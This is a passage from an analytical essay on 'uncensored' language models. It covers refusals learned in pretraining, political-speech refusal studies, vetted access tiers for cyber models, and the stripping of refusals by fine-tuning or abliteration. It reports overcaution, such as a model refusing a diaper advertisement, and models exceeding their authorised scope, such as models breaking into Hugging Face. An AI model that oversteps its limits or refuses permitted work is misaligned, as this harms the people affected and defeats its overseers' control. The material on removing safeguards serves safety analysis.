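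The researchers' test of Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, also supports the second suggestion. Pythia refused 13% of the same requests. After an introduction that described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100%, though many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. So even a model from the family that Morgin.ai used for its baseline sometimes refuses, though no one trained it to. But because the rate depends so heavily on the introduction, the refusals look less like a fixed restriction than a prediction of how a certain kind of character would respond.

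*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes base models trained on responses alone, without the instructions that prompted them. The responses included refusals that explained a safety policy. The resulting models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on matched pairs of instructions and responses. Since they had seen no examples of which requests to refuse, much of their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones must have come from pretraining.

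Some developers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues took web pages that a classifier had rated significantly harmful and turned each into a conversation in which an assistant politely declines and explains why. They also replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher, so the model would see refusals from many kinds of speaker. Changing the label "assistant" to "henchman" might then have less effect on whether the model refuses.

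Sukhbaatar, Weston and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta, intervene earlier, during pretraining. They use a finished assistant to rewrite the pretraining text and to judge the new model's output as it learns, partly to improve safety. A base model made this way would inherit some of the older assistant's habits before its own post-training began.

The effects are measurable in base models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding regular reflections on safety to the training text. Attempts to get harmful text succeeded 9.89% of the time with an ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% for the two versions trained with reflections. The same paper gives two examples of SafeLM, the model from Maini and colleagues, refusing harmless requests. It declined to describe a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare because the style was not appropriate, and it would not help design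 a diaper advertisement because it avoided anything to do with children's products.

All this weakens Hartford's claim to have separated alignment from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In 2023 he could start from a base model that nobody had deliberately taught to refuse. Someone who repeated his recipe on a base model made by the newer methods would start with a model that already refuses some requests, such as one to advertise diapers.

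### Political criticism across borders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a much larger study than the flinch test and covers finished assistants rather than base models. Its headline refusal rates are 34% for criticism of authorities in repressive places and 14% elsewhere. These rates are relevant to both the second view and Hartford's, but interpreting them depends on the details of the study's design.

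In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies with seven kinds of request:

- two for political criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick
- three for a yes-or-no opinion about a leader or government
- two for material that justified or depicted violence against the authorities

It made each request five times about each of four targets in each of ten places, for a total of 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a response. The five restrictive places were Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, all of which enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The five permissive ones were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Board sent all the requests in English from Australia, where none of those laws apply, and switched off the cloud providers' extra content filters.

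An automatic classifier sorted the responses and counted evasions, such as a limerick that contained no criticism, as refusals. It agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks that the Oversight Board gives for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
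| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows suggest that this restriction isn't built into all models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and every limerick, while Gemini 3 Pro, from the same company as Gemini 3 Flash, refused 30% of requests about restrictive places. But Gemini 3 Flash refused 72% of the requests involving violence and Grok 4 Fast refused 73%, compared with more than 90% for each of the other eight models. So every model in the study had some restriction, but the restrictions varied too much to be an unavoidable result of learning from the internet.

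The answers that models did give are better evidence for the second view. The Board asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest. Models were more likely to answer no when the protest was against a restrictive government, and 133 of those 232 "no" answers (57%) mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive governments. A count of refusals would have missed this difference. Warning someone about the dangers of protesting in Saudi Arabia is sensible, but the question was whether there were good reasons to protest.

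Models' explanations of their own refusals did not reveal the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal to make a flyer against Turkey's president cited a rule covering every political figure in every country, but the model then made all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles. Local speech laws don't fully explain the refusals either. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, higher than one of those that restrict such speech. Perhaps the models had learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject, even though criticism is legal there.

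The Board suspects, but could not confirm, that weak associations in the training data explain some of the differences and that later training explains the more consistent ones. State influence may be more direct in Chinese models. Pan and Xu found in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that these models refused substantially more often than others, and they treat this as a form of government censorship.

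No one had removed the refusals from any of the Board's ten models, so the study can't show what restrictions would remain in Claude or Llama if someone did. It does suggest looking for them in the opinions a model gives when it isn't refusing.

### Whether any model could be neutral

Some people go further and conclude that no model can be neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) defines political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that it can't be fully achieved because what looks neutral from one cultural or ideological position looks biased from another.

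*Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of a model called Delphi that passes moral judgments, gives the example of whether a neutral model should report only the scientific consensus on climate change or also acknowledge the skeptics. Reporting only the consensus leaves the skeptics out, but giving each side half the space makes a small minority look like half of the experts. Refusing to discuss the subject isn't neutral either. The Oversight Board's results show that refusal can favor one side, since a model that won't write against the king of Thailand benefits the king.

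A language model can make one answer more likely only by making others less likely. A model that gave every token the same probability would favor nothing, but it would write gibberish. To write sentences, a model has to learn that some continuations are more likely than others, and it learns this from text that somebody collected.

A developer who collected everything would not avoid the problem of selection, because the proportions of the collection would depend on who writes the most. On the internet, that includes advertisers, spammers and people who post constantly, while some languages would barely appear. Removing the spam would mean selecting again. *Apolitical Intelligence?* warns that supposed neutrality tends to present the dominant view as simply normal, and an unfiltered corpus would be especially prone to this.

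It seems right that no model is neutral, but it doesn't follow that every model is censored, and people who make the second claim often argue only for the first. If every choice of text is censorship, then a publisher censors every manuscript she rejects. The word would no longer distinguish a developer that removes spam from a government that imprisons people for insulting a king. The claim that every model is censored would also be true by definition, so no test, including Morgin.ai's, could count for or against it.

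Defenders of the second view can replace the word "censorship" with "restriction" or "selection" and lose some rhetorical force but keep most of their argument. The novelist's prose may still be blander than she wants, and nobody may have told her why. They can also point out that deliberate cases are common enough without stretching any definition. Google's filtering of Gemma 2 and the use of harmful web pages to teach refusals were both decisions about content.

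Even if every model keeps some restriction, some models are more restricted than others. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that approximating neutrality is practical and worth pursuing, which makes sense only if some models come closer to it than others. The same is true of restriction. A model trained on the Pile and one trained on text cleaned by three rounds of filtering both reflect choices, but a novelist writing with them would notice the difference by the end of her first chapter.

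Two of the four meanings of "fully uncensored" set out earlier contain the word "deliberately", without which no trained model could qualify. Under those two meanings, a model could qualify if its developer had never selected text or trained replies to make certain content less likely. Establishing whether a particular model does qualify requires records of what the developer removed and why. Anyone can inspect the Pile, but the training data for Qwen and Gemma is not open in this way. Hobbyists who delete those models' refusals and relabel them "uncensored" have no more access to the data than their users do.

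## The case for giving less filtered models only to vetted users

The third view holds that what matters in practice is who may use less filtered versions of powerful models, whether or not any model is fully uncensored. It holds that access should go only to people whom the developer has checked and continues to supervise. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such systems for cybersecurity, using access tiers, which are levels of permission that open a less restricted model or setting to users who meet stated conditions.

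### Why it matters who is asking

Suppose a hospital engineer hears of a flaw in the software on the hospital's servers and wants to know whether anyone could break in through it. The usual way to find out is to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and try it on a copy of the system. A criminal who plans to hold the hospital to ransom needs the same program and may ask a model for it in the same words. A model that can't tell the two apart must either refuse the engineer or help the criminal.

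Reading the request more closely doesn't solve this, because the difference lies outside the request. Anthropic made a similar point when it expanded Project Glasswing, its program that lets selected organizations test their defenses with its strongest cyber models. Because cybersecurity has both helpful and destructive uses, the company considered building safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release a major challenge. It knew of no developer that had built them.

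Refusals also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the people responding to the attack could not use frontier models to help them.

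A simple calculation shows why vetting might help. Let G be the benefit of answering a defender, H the harm of answering an attacker, and a the share of attackers among the people asking. Answering everyone does more good than harm when

(1 − a) × G > a × H, which is the same as a < G ÷ (G + H)

Suppose that answering one attacker does 99 times as much harm as answering one defender does good. The developer should answer only if less than 1% of the people asking are attackers. If attackers make up 3% of the general public, it should refuse everyone. But if vetting turns away 90% of the attackers and 20% of the defenders, attackers make up only about 0.4% of those who remain, so the developer should answer them.

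These numbers are invented, but they show where people can reasonably disagree. Someone who thinks attackers can get equally good help elsewhere will set H low and see little need for a check. Someone who thinks a single answer could shut down a power grid will set H so high that no realistic check is good enough. The case for vetting is strongest between these positions, where the harm is large enough to justify refusing strangers but too small to justify refusing everyone.

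In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI claims that the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. This gives defenders a chance to repair their systems first, though OpenAI warns that the chance may shrink as offensive abilities improve. If OpenAI is right, delay helps attackers. But its claim may not hold for later models that it trained specifically to write exploits, and the argument also depends on how quickly organizations install the repairs.

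Academics had proposed something similar before the companies built it. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes an option between publishing a model and keeping it secret. The developer keeps the weights but lets people use the model, with controls on what they do with it and whether they can modify or copy it. Evžen Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) applies the idea to individual answers. Wybitul argues that a safety system that lacks information about who is asking, and why, will refuse some legitimate requests and answer some harmful ones. He proposes giving answers that have both good and bad uses only to verified users. The paper is a conceptual proposal and doesn't report a trial, so it can't establish the claim in its title.

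### How a tier works

A tier requires a hosted model, because only a provider that handles every request can treat two users differently. In the notation used earlier, p depends on the model and b on the classifiers around it. A tier makes at least one of these depend on the user, u, so the probability of receiving an answer y to a request x becomes:

p_u(y | x) × (1 − b_u(x, y))

The provider can relax the classifiers for approved users, which changes b. It can also give them a model with different training, which changes p. The first option is simpler because everyone can share the same model.

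A freelance researcher who looks for software flaws to earn rewards might apply for Anthropic's lowest tier. According to the company's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, she needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. She also describes her security work and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. If it approves her, its safeguards interrupt her security work less often, but only on the account she applied from, and nobody else may use her access.

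OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes similar conditions for Daybreak, the company's program for cyber defenders:

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identity verification | Photo ID for the applicant; legal name, address and registration number for an organization |
| Purpose | Authorized security work, with legal attestations | A description of the work; separate approval for work done for customers |
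| Account security | Hardware security keys for all individual accounts from September 2026 | Multi-factor login and keys that expire within seven days; stricter rules in higher tiers |
| Supervision | Monitoring | Data retention and human review of automated flags, with some exceptions |
| What approval changes | The classifiers, or the model itself | The cyber safeguards, by an amount that depends on the tier |

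An identity check keeps some attackers out and makes the others easier to trace. Asking applicants to state their purpose lets the company compare it with their later behavior. If the freelancer said she analyzes malware and then starts probing a bank's network, Anthropic has grounds to act without proving that she is a criminal. Account security matters because a thief who takes over an approved account also gets its permissions. Monitoring gives the company a second chance to catch anyone the application process should have rejected.

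Some of these conditions rest on trust, because organizations only attest to Anthropic that they have background checks and control their own devices. Other conditions are harder to evade. In Anthropic's developer console, for example, a group of users gets no special access until its settings meet the requirements. If an organization exceeds its permitted number of users in the higher tiers, all its groups lose access until it is back under the limit.

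Supervision also has a gap. Anthropic normally requires data retention to detect misuse, but organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally without it. The exemption makes sense, since a bank may not want an AI company to store details of its weaknesses, but it leaves Anthropic with less data to examine if something goes wrong. The company plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which might be a reasonable compromise.

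Anthropic may turn away an organization even if it proves its identity. According to an earlier October version of the guide, the company considers whether someone might divert the capabilities or a government might compel access to them, and it takes more care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest applicant with a lawful purpose can therefore be rejected because of where it operates or whom it works for.

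### OpenAI's two ways of lifting restrictions

OpenAI was already preparing a trusted access program in December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the score of OpenAI's models on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company expected that some future models might reach "High", the second-highest level of dangerous capability in its Preparedness Framework, below "Critical".

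OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program began in February 2026. A month later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had three levels of access. The public got the model with standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, and a smaller group got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialized work such as authorized penetration tests. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June.

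On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the system-level safeguards that screen the public's cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by training Sol further to improve some hacking skills and reduce refusals. Blue therefore changes only b, while Red also changes p.

OpenAI measured the effect with an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer:

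| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters around Sol raised the completion rate by half a percentage point, and replacing Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber raised it by another 93 points. With Daybreak Blue, the model itself still refused almost everything in the test. If Sol answers 2.0% of requests without filters, the filters blocked only a quarter of those answers, bringing the rate down to 1.5%. Even that fraction is uncertain without the number of requests, because half a percentage point would be a single request in a test of 200.

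These results support the distinction between restrictions around a model and restrictions inside it. A defender with Daybreak Blue has a model with no system-level cyber filter, but for this kind of request it is almost as restricted as the public version. Removing the filter would have made a much bigger difference if filters were the main source of the restrictions.

The test doesn't show how much Daybreak Blue helps most defenders, for whom OpenAI recommends it as the starting point. OpenAI designed the test to measure the refusals that GPT-5.6-Cyber was meant to reduce, so it consists of requests that Sol was likely to refuse. Blue is for more routine work, such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins, where the outside filters may cause more trouble than the model's own refusals.

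A less restricted model can complete more requests but do some of them less well. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol was better at finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI believes this is because the Cyber model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test under the standard limit on the number of steps. Infosecurity Magazine's statement that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed the other models at every task is therefore wrong.

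### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released its next specialized model, a version of GPT-6 Astra, on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model finds exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern about misuse.

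In a test called RemoteExploitBench, as in August's test, a general model without the outside filters still refused nearly everything. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so there were probably about 20. This is a small test and a different one from August's, which also produced a 95% figure.

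Unlike its predecessor, GPT-6 Cyber also seems more capable than the general model on most cyber work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), it outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those Astra did not refuse. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Approved users therefore got a more capable model as well as fewer refusals, which makes approving the wrong person more dangerous.

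All these scores come from OpenAI, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited. However, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, classified 81 of the flaws that OpenAI found with the model as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. This is decent evidence that the model is useful to defenders, but no outsider appears to have checked its refusal rates.

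### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in 2026 by giving about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the organizations added in June included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications.

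Anthropic then applied the same idea to Fable 5, which is for the public, and Mythos 5, its counterpart without the safety classifiers. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, a separate program for security professionals, an earlier form of the Cyber Verification Program, already gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models.

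On 6 October 2026 Anthropic combined Glasswing and this second program into one system with three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Investigating break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
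| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Examples of security conditions | Multi-factor login | Also background checks and organization-controlled devices | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. A firm that tests other companies' security can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a client reference or similar proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government together review each applicant for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review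 for the models they already use.

Every tier includes the newer Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. The freelance researcher can use Mythos 5.1, whose predecessor was available only to a limited group a few months earlier, but would face more blocks than a bank's testing team. Mythos used to be the name of the version without the classifiers, but users can no longer tell from the name alone how restricted the model is.

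Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports a test of three of the possible settings. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model attempted each challenge five times under each setting:

| Setting | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
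|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The last row helps distinguish what the model was allowed to do from what it was able to do. Nothing blocked the model in the other 16 trials under Red Team Access, so it presumably failed because the challenges were hard. Under Defense Access, all four unblocked trials succeeded, but that could easily be luck. If an unblocked trial has a 68% chance of success, as the last row suggests, four out of four would succeed about 21% of the time. The four successes may also have come from one easy challenge, since the trials are repeated attempts at only ten problems.

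Staged attacks are mostly work for the tier above Defense Access, so blocking 46 of 50 trials doesn't necessarily mean that Defense Access fails defenders. The four trials that got through might matter more to someone worried about misuse. Neither number shows how often the tier blocks the malware analysis and other defensive work it is supposed to allow. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still meet refusals and blocks on permitted work, and measuring how often that happens would better show whether the tier works as intended.

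Anthropic tested one model under different safeguards, and the number of completed trials went from 0 to 34. When OpenAI removed the system-level safeguards from one model, the results barely changed until it switched to a model with different training. The tests differ too much to compare their percentages, but they suggest that Anthropic relies more on classifiers to stop the public from doing advanced cyber work, while OpenAI relies on both classifiers and refusals trained into the model.

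Anthropic's approach makes tiers easy to run, because the company can adjust a setting without training and testing another model. It also seems more fragile if the weights leak. A thief who ran Opus 5.5 without Anthropic's classifiers might get something close to the behavior in the last row of the table, while a thief with GPT-5.6 Sol would still have to deal with the model's own refusals. OpenAI takes on a different risk, because the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber already have most of the relevant refusals trained away.

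Supporters of tiered access can also point to results. Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. The company thinks this is probably an undercount because it has data from only some of the partners. But the total doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners would have found with a public model or older tools. It also doesn't show how many attackers the vetting kept out, which is the other half of the argument. Neither company's test results include an estimate of that number, which is the difference between the values of a before and after the check in the earlier calculation.

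### What the highest tiers still forbid

Even users in the least restricted tier don't get a model that does anything they ask. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, and physical damage. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, though careful criminals are unlikely to state theirs. Users with Red Team Access still face real-time blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware, according to Help Net Security. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks, but its users must still follow the full usage policy.

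Approval also covers only one subject. Anthropic's program adjusts its cyber safeguards but leaves its biology safeguards in place, so a power company's testing team has no more freedom to ask about pathogens than anyone else. Neither program would help the novelist from earlier sections if her chatbot refused to write a murder scene. A supporter of Hartford might fairly say that tiered access solves the problem only for security professionals.

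OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Cyber for actions that exceed a user's authorization, limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, and by default accepts requests from software only if they come from approved networks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on reporting by CyberScoop, adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behavior.

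Approved users can't retrain the model either. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a guide for software developers, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. Unlike someone who downloads an open-weight model, a Daybreak customer only has temporary access to a model on somebody else's computer. If OpenAI decides it approved the wrong company, it can close the account, but it can't take back any exploits the company has already written.

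The companies differ on how far an approved firm may share its access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes security partners building the company's cyber models into their products and services. Axios reports that these partners include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. Anthropic asks firms to apply separately for each service. If a firm's own staff use Claude on a customer's behalf, the customer may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers give the model instructions. This rule limits use of the model to people Anthropic has approved, while OpenAI's partners can bring some of the benefits to many more organizations. As access widens, a developer has to rely more on its partners' judgment about whom to include.

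Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. The Hugging Face break-in shows that this risk is real, since no malicious customer had requested it. A hospital engineer with a clean record might ask a model to test one server, and the model might attack another.

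OpenAI tried to measure this by giving models a chance to exploit a service outside the permitted scope. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went outside that scope in 5.51% of the graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided the forbidden service every time. The improvement is large, but the test covers one kind of violation in a controlled setting, and a company running thousands of agents could still see occasional violations. Goller argued that the controls that matter are in the customer's own systems, which should limit what a model can reach. OpenAI similarly recommends that customers run such work in isolated environments and supervise the model.

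### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Some of the least restricted models are never released to customers. Developers keep internal "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Their users include staff who measure dangerous capabilities and researchers who need examples of harmful answers to train and test classifiers.

The main reason for having less filtered models is that refusals hide what a model can do. Astra with Daybreak Blue scored zero on RemoteExploitBench because it refused every task, so testers can't conclude from its score that it is incapable of remote exploits. If somebody later removed the refusals, the developer would learn the model's real ability only when it could already be misused. A helpful-only version lets the developer measure that ability before release.

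GPT-5.6-Cyber resembles a helpful-only model within a narrow field. OpenAI trained it to refuse less on certain cyber tasks, whereas a helpful-only model gets no refusal training on any subject. A helpful-only model is therefore the closest thing a laboratory has to what Hartford wanted, and it is much more capable than most free downloads. Developers keep such models to a small group of employees because a stolen one could assist with many kinds of crime, while an approved Daybreak customer who turns out to be a criminal has a dangerous tool for only one.

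A helpful-only model still has some restrictions. Like Hartford's models, it normally reflects its pretraining data and the examples that taught it to follow instructions. An employee with the highest level of access may therefore have a model that answers every question but can provide little information on subjects its developer chose to leave out of the training data.

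## What fine-tuning can restore and what it cannot

Removing a model's refusals does not supply information that was filtered out of its training data, so a model that answers every question can still get the answers wrong. Supporting a claim that a model is "uncensored" therefore requires testing both whether it refuses and whether its answers are correct.

Let w be the probability that a model attempts an answer and k the probability that an attempted answer is correct. A user then gets a correct answer with probability

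w × k

Suppose someone removes a model's refusals and w rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If the model knows the subject well, with k = 0.9, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.18 to 0.72. If the developer filtered the subject out of the training data and k is 0.05, the chance rises from 0.01 to 0.04. Someone who only counted refusals would find the two models equally uncensored.

### Willingness to answer

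Developers teach most refusals late in training, on top of abilities the model already has. Researchers have repeatedly found that further training or an edit to the weights can weaken the refusals while leaving most of those abilities in place.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) measured the effect in models that people share online. The preprint profiles 8,608 entries on the largest model-sharing site whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened the safeguards. Together they had about 43 million downloads, not many more than one popular Qwen model. Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and to five unaltered ones. The requests covered subjects such as fraud, criminal instructions and election disinformation, and some mainly concerned Chinese regulations.

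Another language model graded the responses. For the peer-reviewed version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which came out a month later, Sokhansanj labelled 300 responses by hand and compared several possible graders with these labels. The preprint's grader had agreed with the labels on whether a model complied in 89.0% of cases, and GPT-5 agreed in 99.7%. Sokhansanj therefore switched to GPT-5, and the results changed somewhat:

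| Version | Altered models complied | Unaltered models complied |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, September 2025 | 74.1% | 18.8% |
| Peer-reviewed article, October 2025 | 80.0% | 19.2% |

The later figures are more reliable, although one person both finalized the requests and labelled the responses. One DeepSeek model also raises the average for the unaltered models. It complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%.

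These averages compare different sets of models. The preprint's results for individual models allow a fairer comparison, between a model and altered versions of the same model:

| Original model | Complied before alteration | Complied after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion weights | 4% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion weights | 12% | 82% in one version, 96% in another |
| A DeepSeek model, 14 billion weights | 41% | 59% |

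The figures are approximate because they come from the weaker grader. Still, the DeepSeek model started with the fewest refusals and ended with the most, and two versions of the larger Qwen model differ by 14 points. The result depends heavily on who altered the model and how. Size seems to matter much less, since Sokhansanj found no systematic relationship between a model's number of weights and its compliance.

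### The requests that altered models still decline

If altered models comply with 80% of unsafe requests, Sokhansanj's grading scale allows for five outcomes in the other 20%. A model may refuse flatly, refuse with an explanation, answer a safer question than the one it received, return an error, or produce nonsense such as one word repeated many times.

In the peer-reviewed version, 0.6% of the altered models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense. That leaves about 17% for refusals and safer substitutes, so most of the failures to comply look like caution rather than malfunction. Some of the substitutes may be misunderstandings, because a model that misreads a request can answer a different one.

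The preprint suggests in one place that safety training may be causing the nonsense by preventing an intelligible answer, and in another that the alteration made the models unstable. The second explanation seems more likely because the unaltered models produced no errors or nonsense.

Not all of the compliance is useful either. The scale counts a vague response as partial compliance even if it gives the user no real guidance. The preprint's results for the 20 altered models average about 64% full compliance and another 10% partial compliance. The grader also judged whether an answer was complete but didn't check whether it was true, so a detailed but false answer would count as full compliance. The study therefore measures w but provides almost no evidence about k.

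The alterations also worked unevenly. Compliance with harmful instructions rose from about zero to more than 75%, but compliance with requests for biased or stereotyped material rose the least. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who alter models may not care much about bias. If so, an altered model reflects the priorities of whoever altered it as well as those of the original developer.

### Whether altered models become less accurate

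Sokhansanj concludes that a model's safeguards can be removed without reducing its abilities. The evidence is the low rate of errors and nonsense, which is weak support because a model could lose a tenth of what it knows about chemistry and still write fluently about it. Sokhansanj also cites earlier work in which removing safeguards had little effect on general test scores, but did not run such tests on these 20 models.

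The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, is more cautious in *Guardrails Under Test*. It reports that models stripped of their refusals can perform measurably worse and behave quite differently from the originals, and it describes the outcome for the largest models as uncertain. A model's own developer may be better at avoiding this damage, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber refuses less than the company's general model and outperforms it on most cyber work.

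These claims are compatible, because how much ability a model loses may depend on how carefully it is altered. Asking each altered model and its original the same questions on harmless subjects would measure the loss. But even a noticeable loss might not change the practical conclusion. In the example above, a fall in k from 0.9 to 0.8 would reduce the chance of a correct answer from 0.72 to 0.64, still far above the 0.18 the user had before.

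### Safeguards from pretraining

If refusals are easy to remove because developers add them late, it makes sense to try teaching caution earlier. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. ("Abliteration" is a common name for editing out a model's refusals.) They used six versions of a 1.7-billion-weight model from the *Safety Pretraining* project of Maini and colleagues, four ordinary open models, and an edited copy of each, for a total of 20 systems. They gave each system 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones.

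The six versions differed in what the developers had done during pretraining:

| Measures taken in pretraining | Refusals of harmful requests after the edit |
|---|---|
| None | Fell |
| Kept only text rated safe | Fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe text rewritten as educational material | Fell for many requests, from the highest starting level |
| The same, plus tags marking harmful text | Changed little |
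| Safe and rewritten text, plus example refusals | Fell less than without the examples |
| All of these | Changed least |

The version that looked safest before the edit was therefore not the safest afterwards. Agnihotri and colleagues think a single safety measure tends to concentrate a model's caution in one part of its internal activity, where an edit can remove it, while combining several measures spreads it more widely. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low throughout, so the refusals that remained after the edit don't come from a model that declines everything.

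This is encouraging for developers, but the models were small and the researchers applied only one type of edit, with no further training. When EleutherAI fine-tuned other models from the same project, the filtered ones did not consistently resist it better than the unfiltered ones, so a safeguard that survives an edit may not survive further training.

Qwen 3, one of the four ordinary models, illustrates the same problem. It lost no refusals in the experiment, but other people found ways to make it comply. Three altered versions in Sokhansanj's preprint complied with between 78% and 90% of unsafe requests, so the experiment's result does not show that Alibaba had found a durable safeguard.

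### Knowledge left out of the training data

The most detailed evidence on knowledge comes from EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, which compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with and without text related to biological threats. All the models had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens, so any large difference in their scores should come from filtering out that text.

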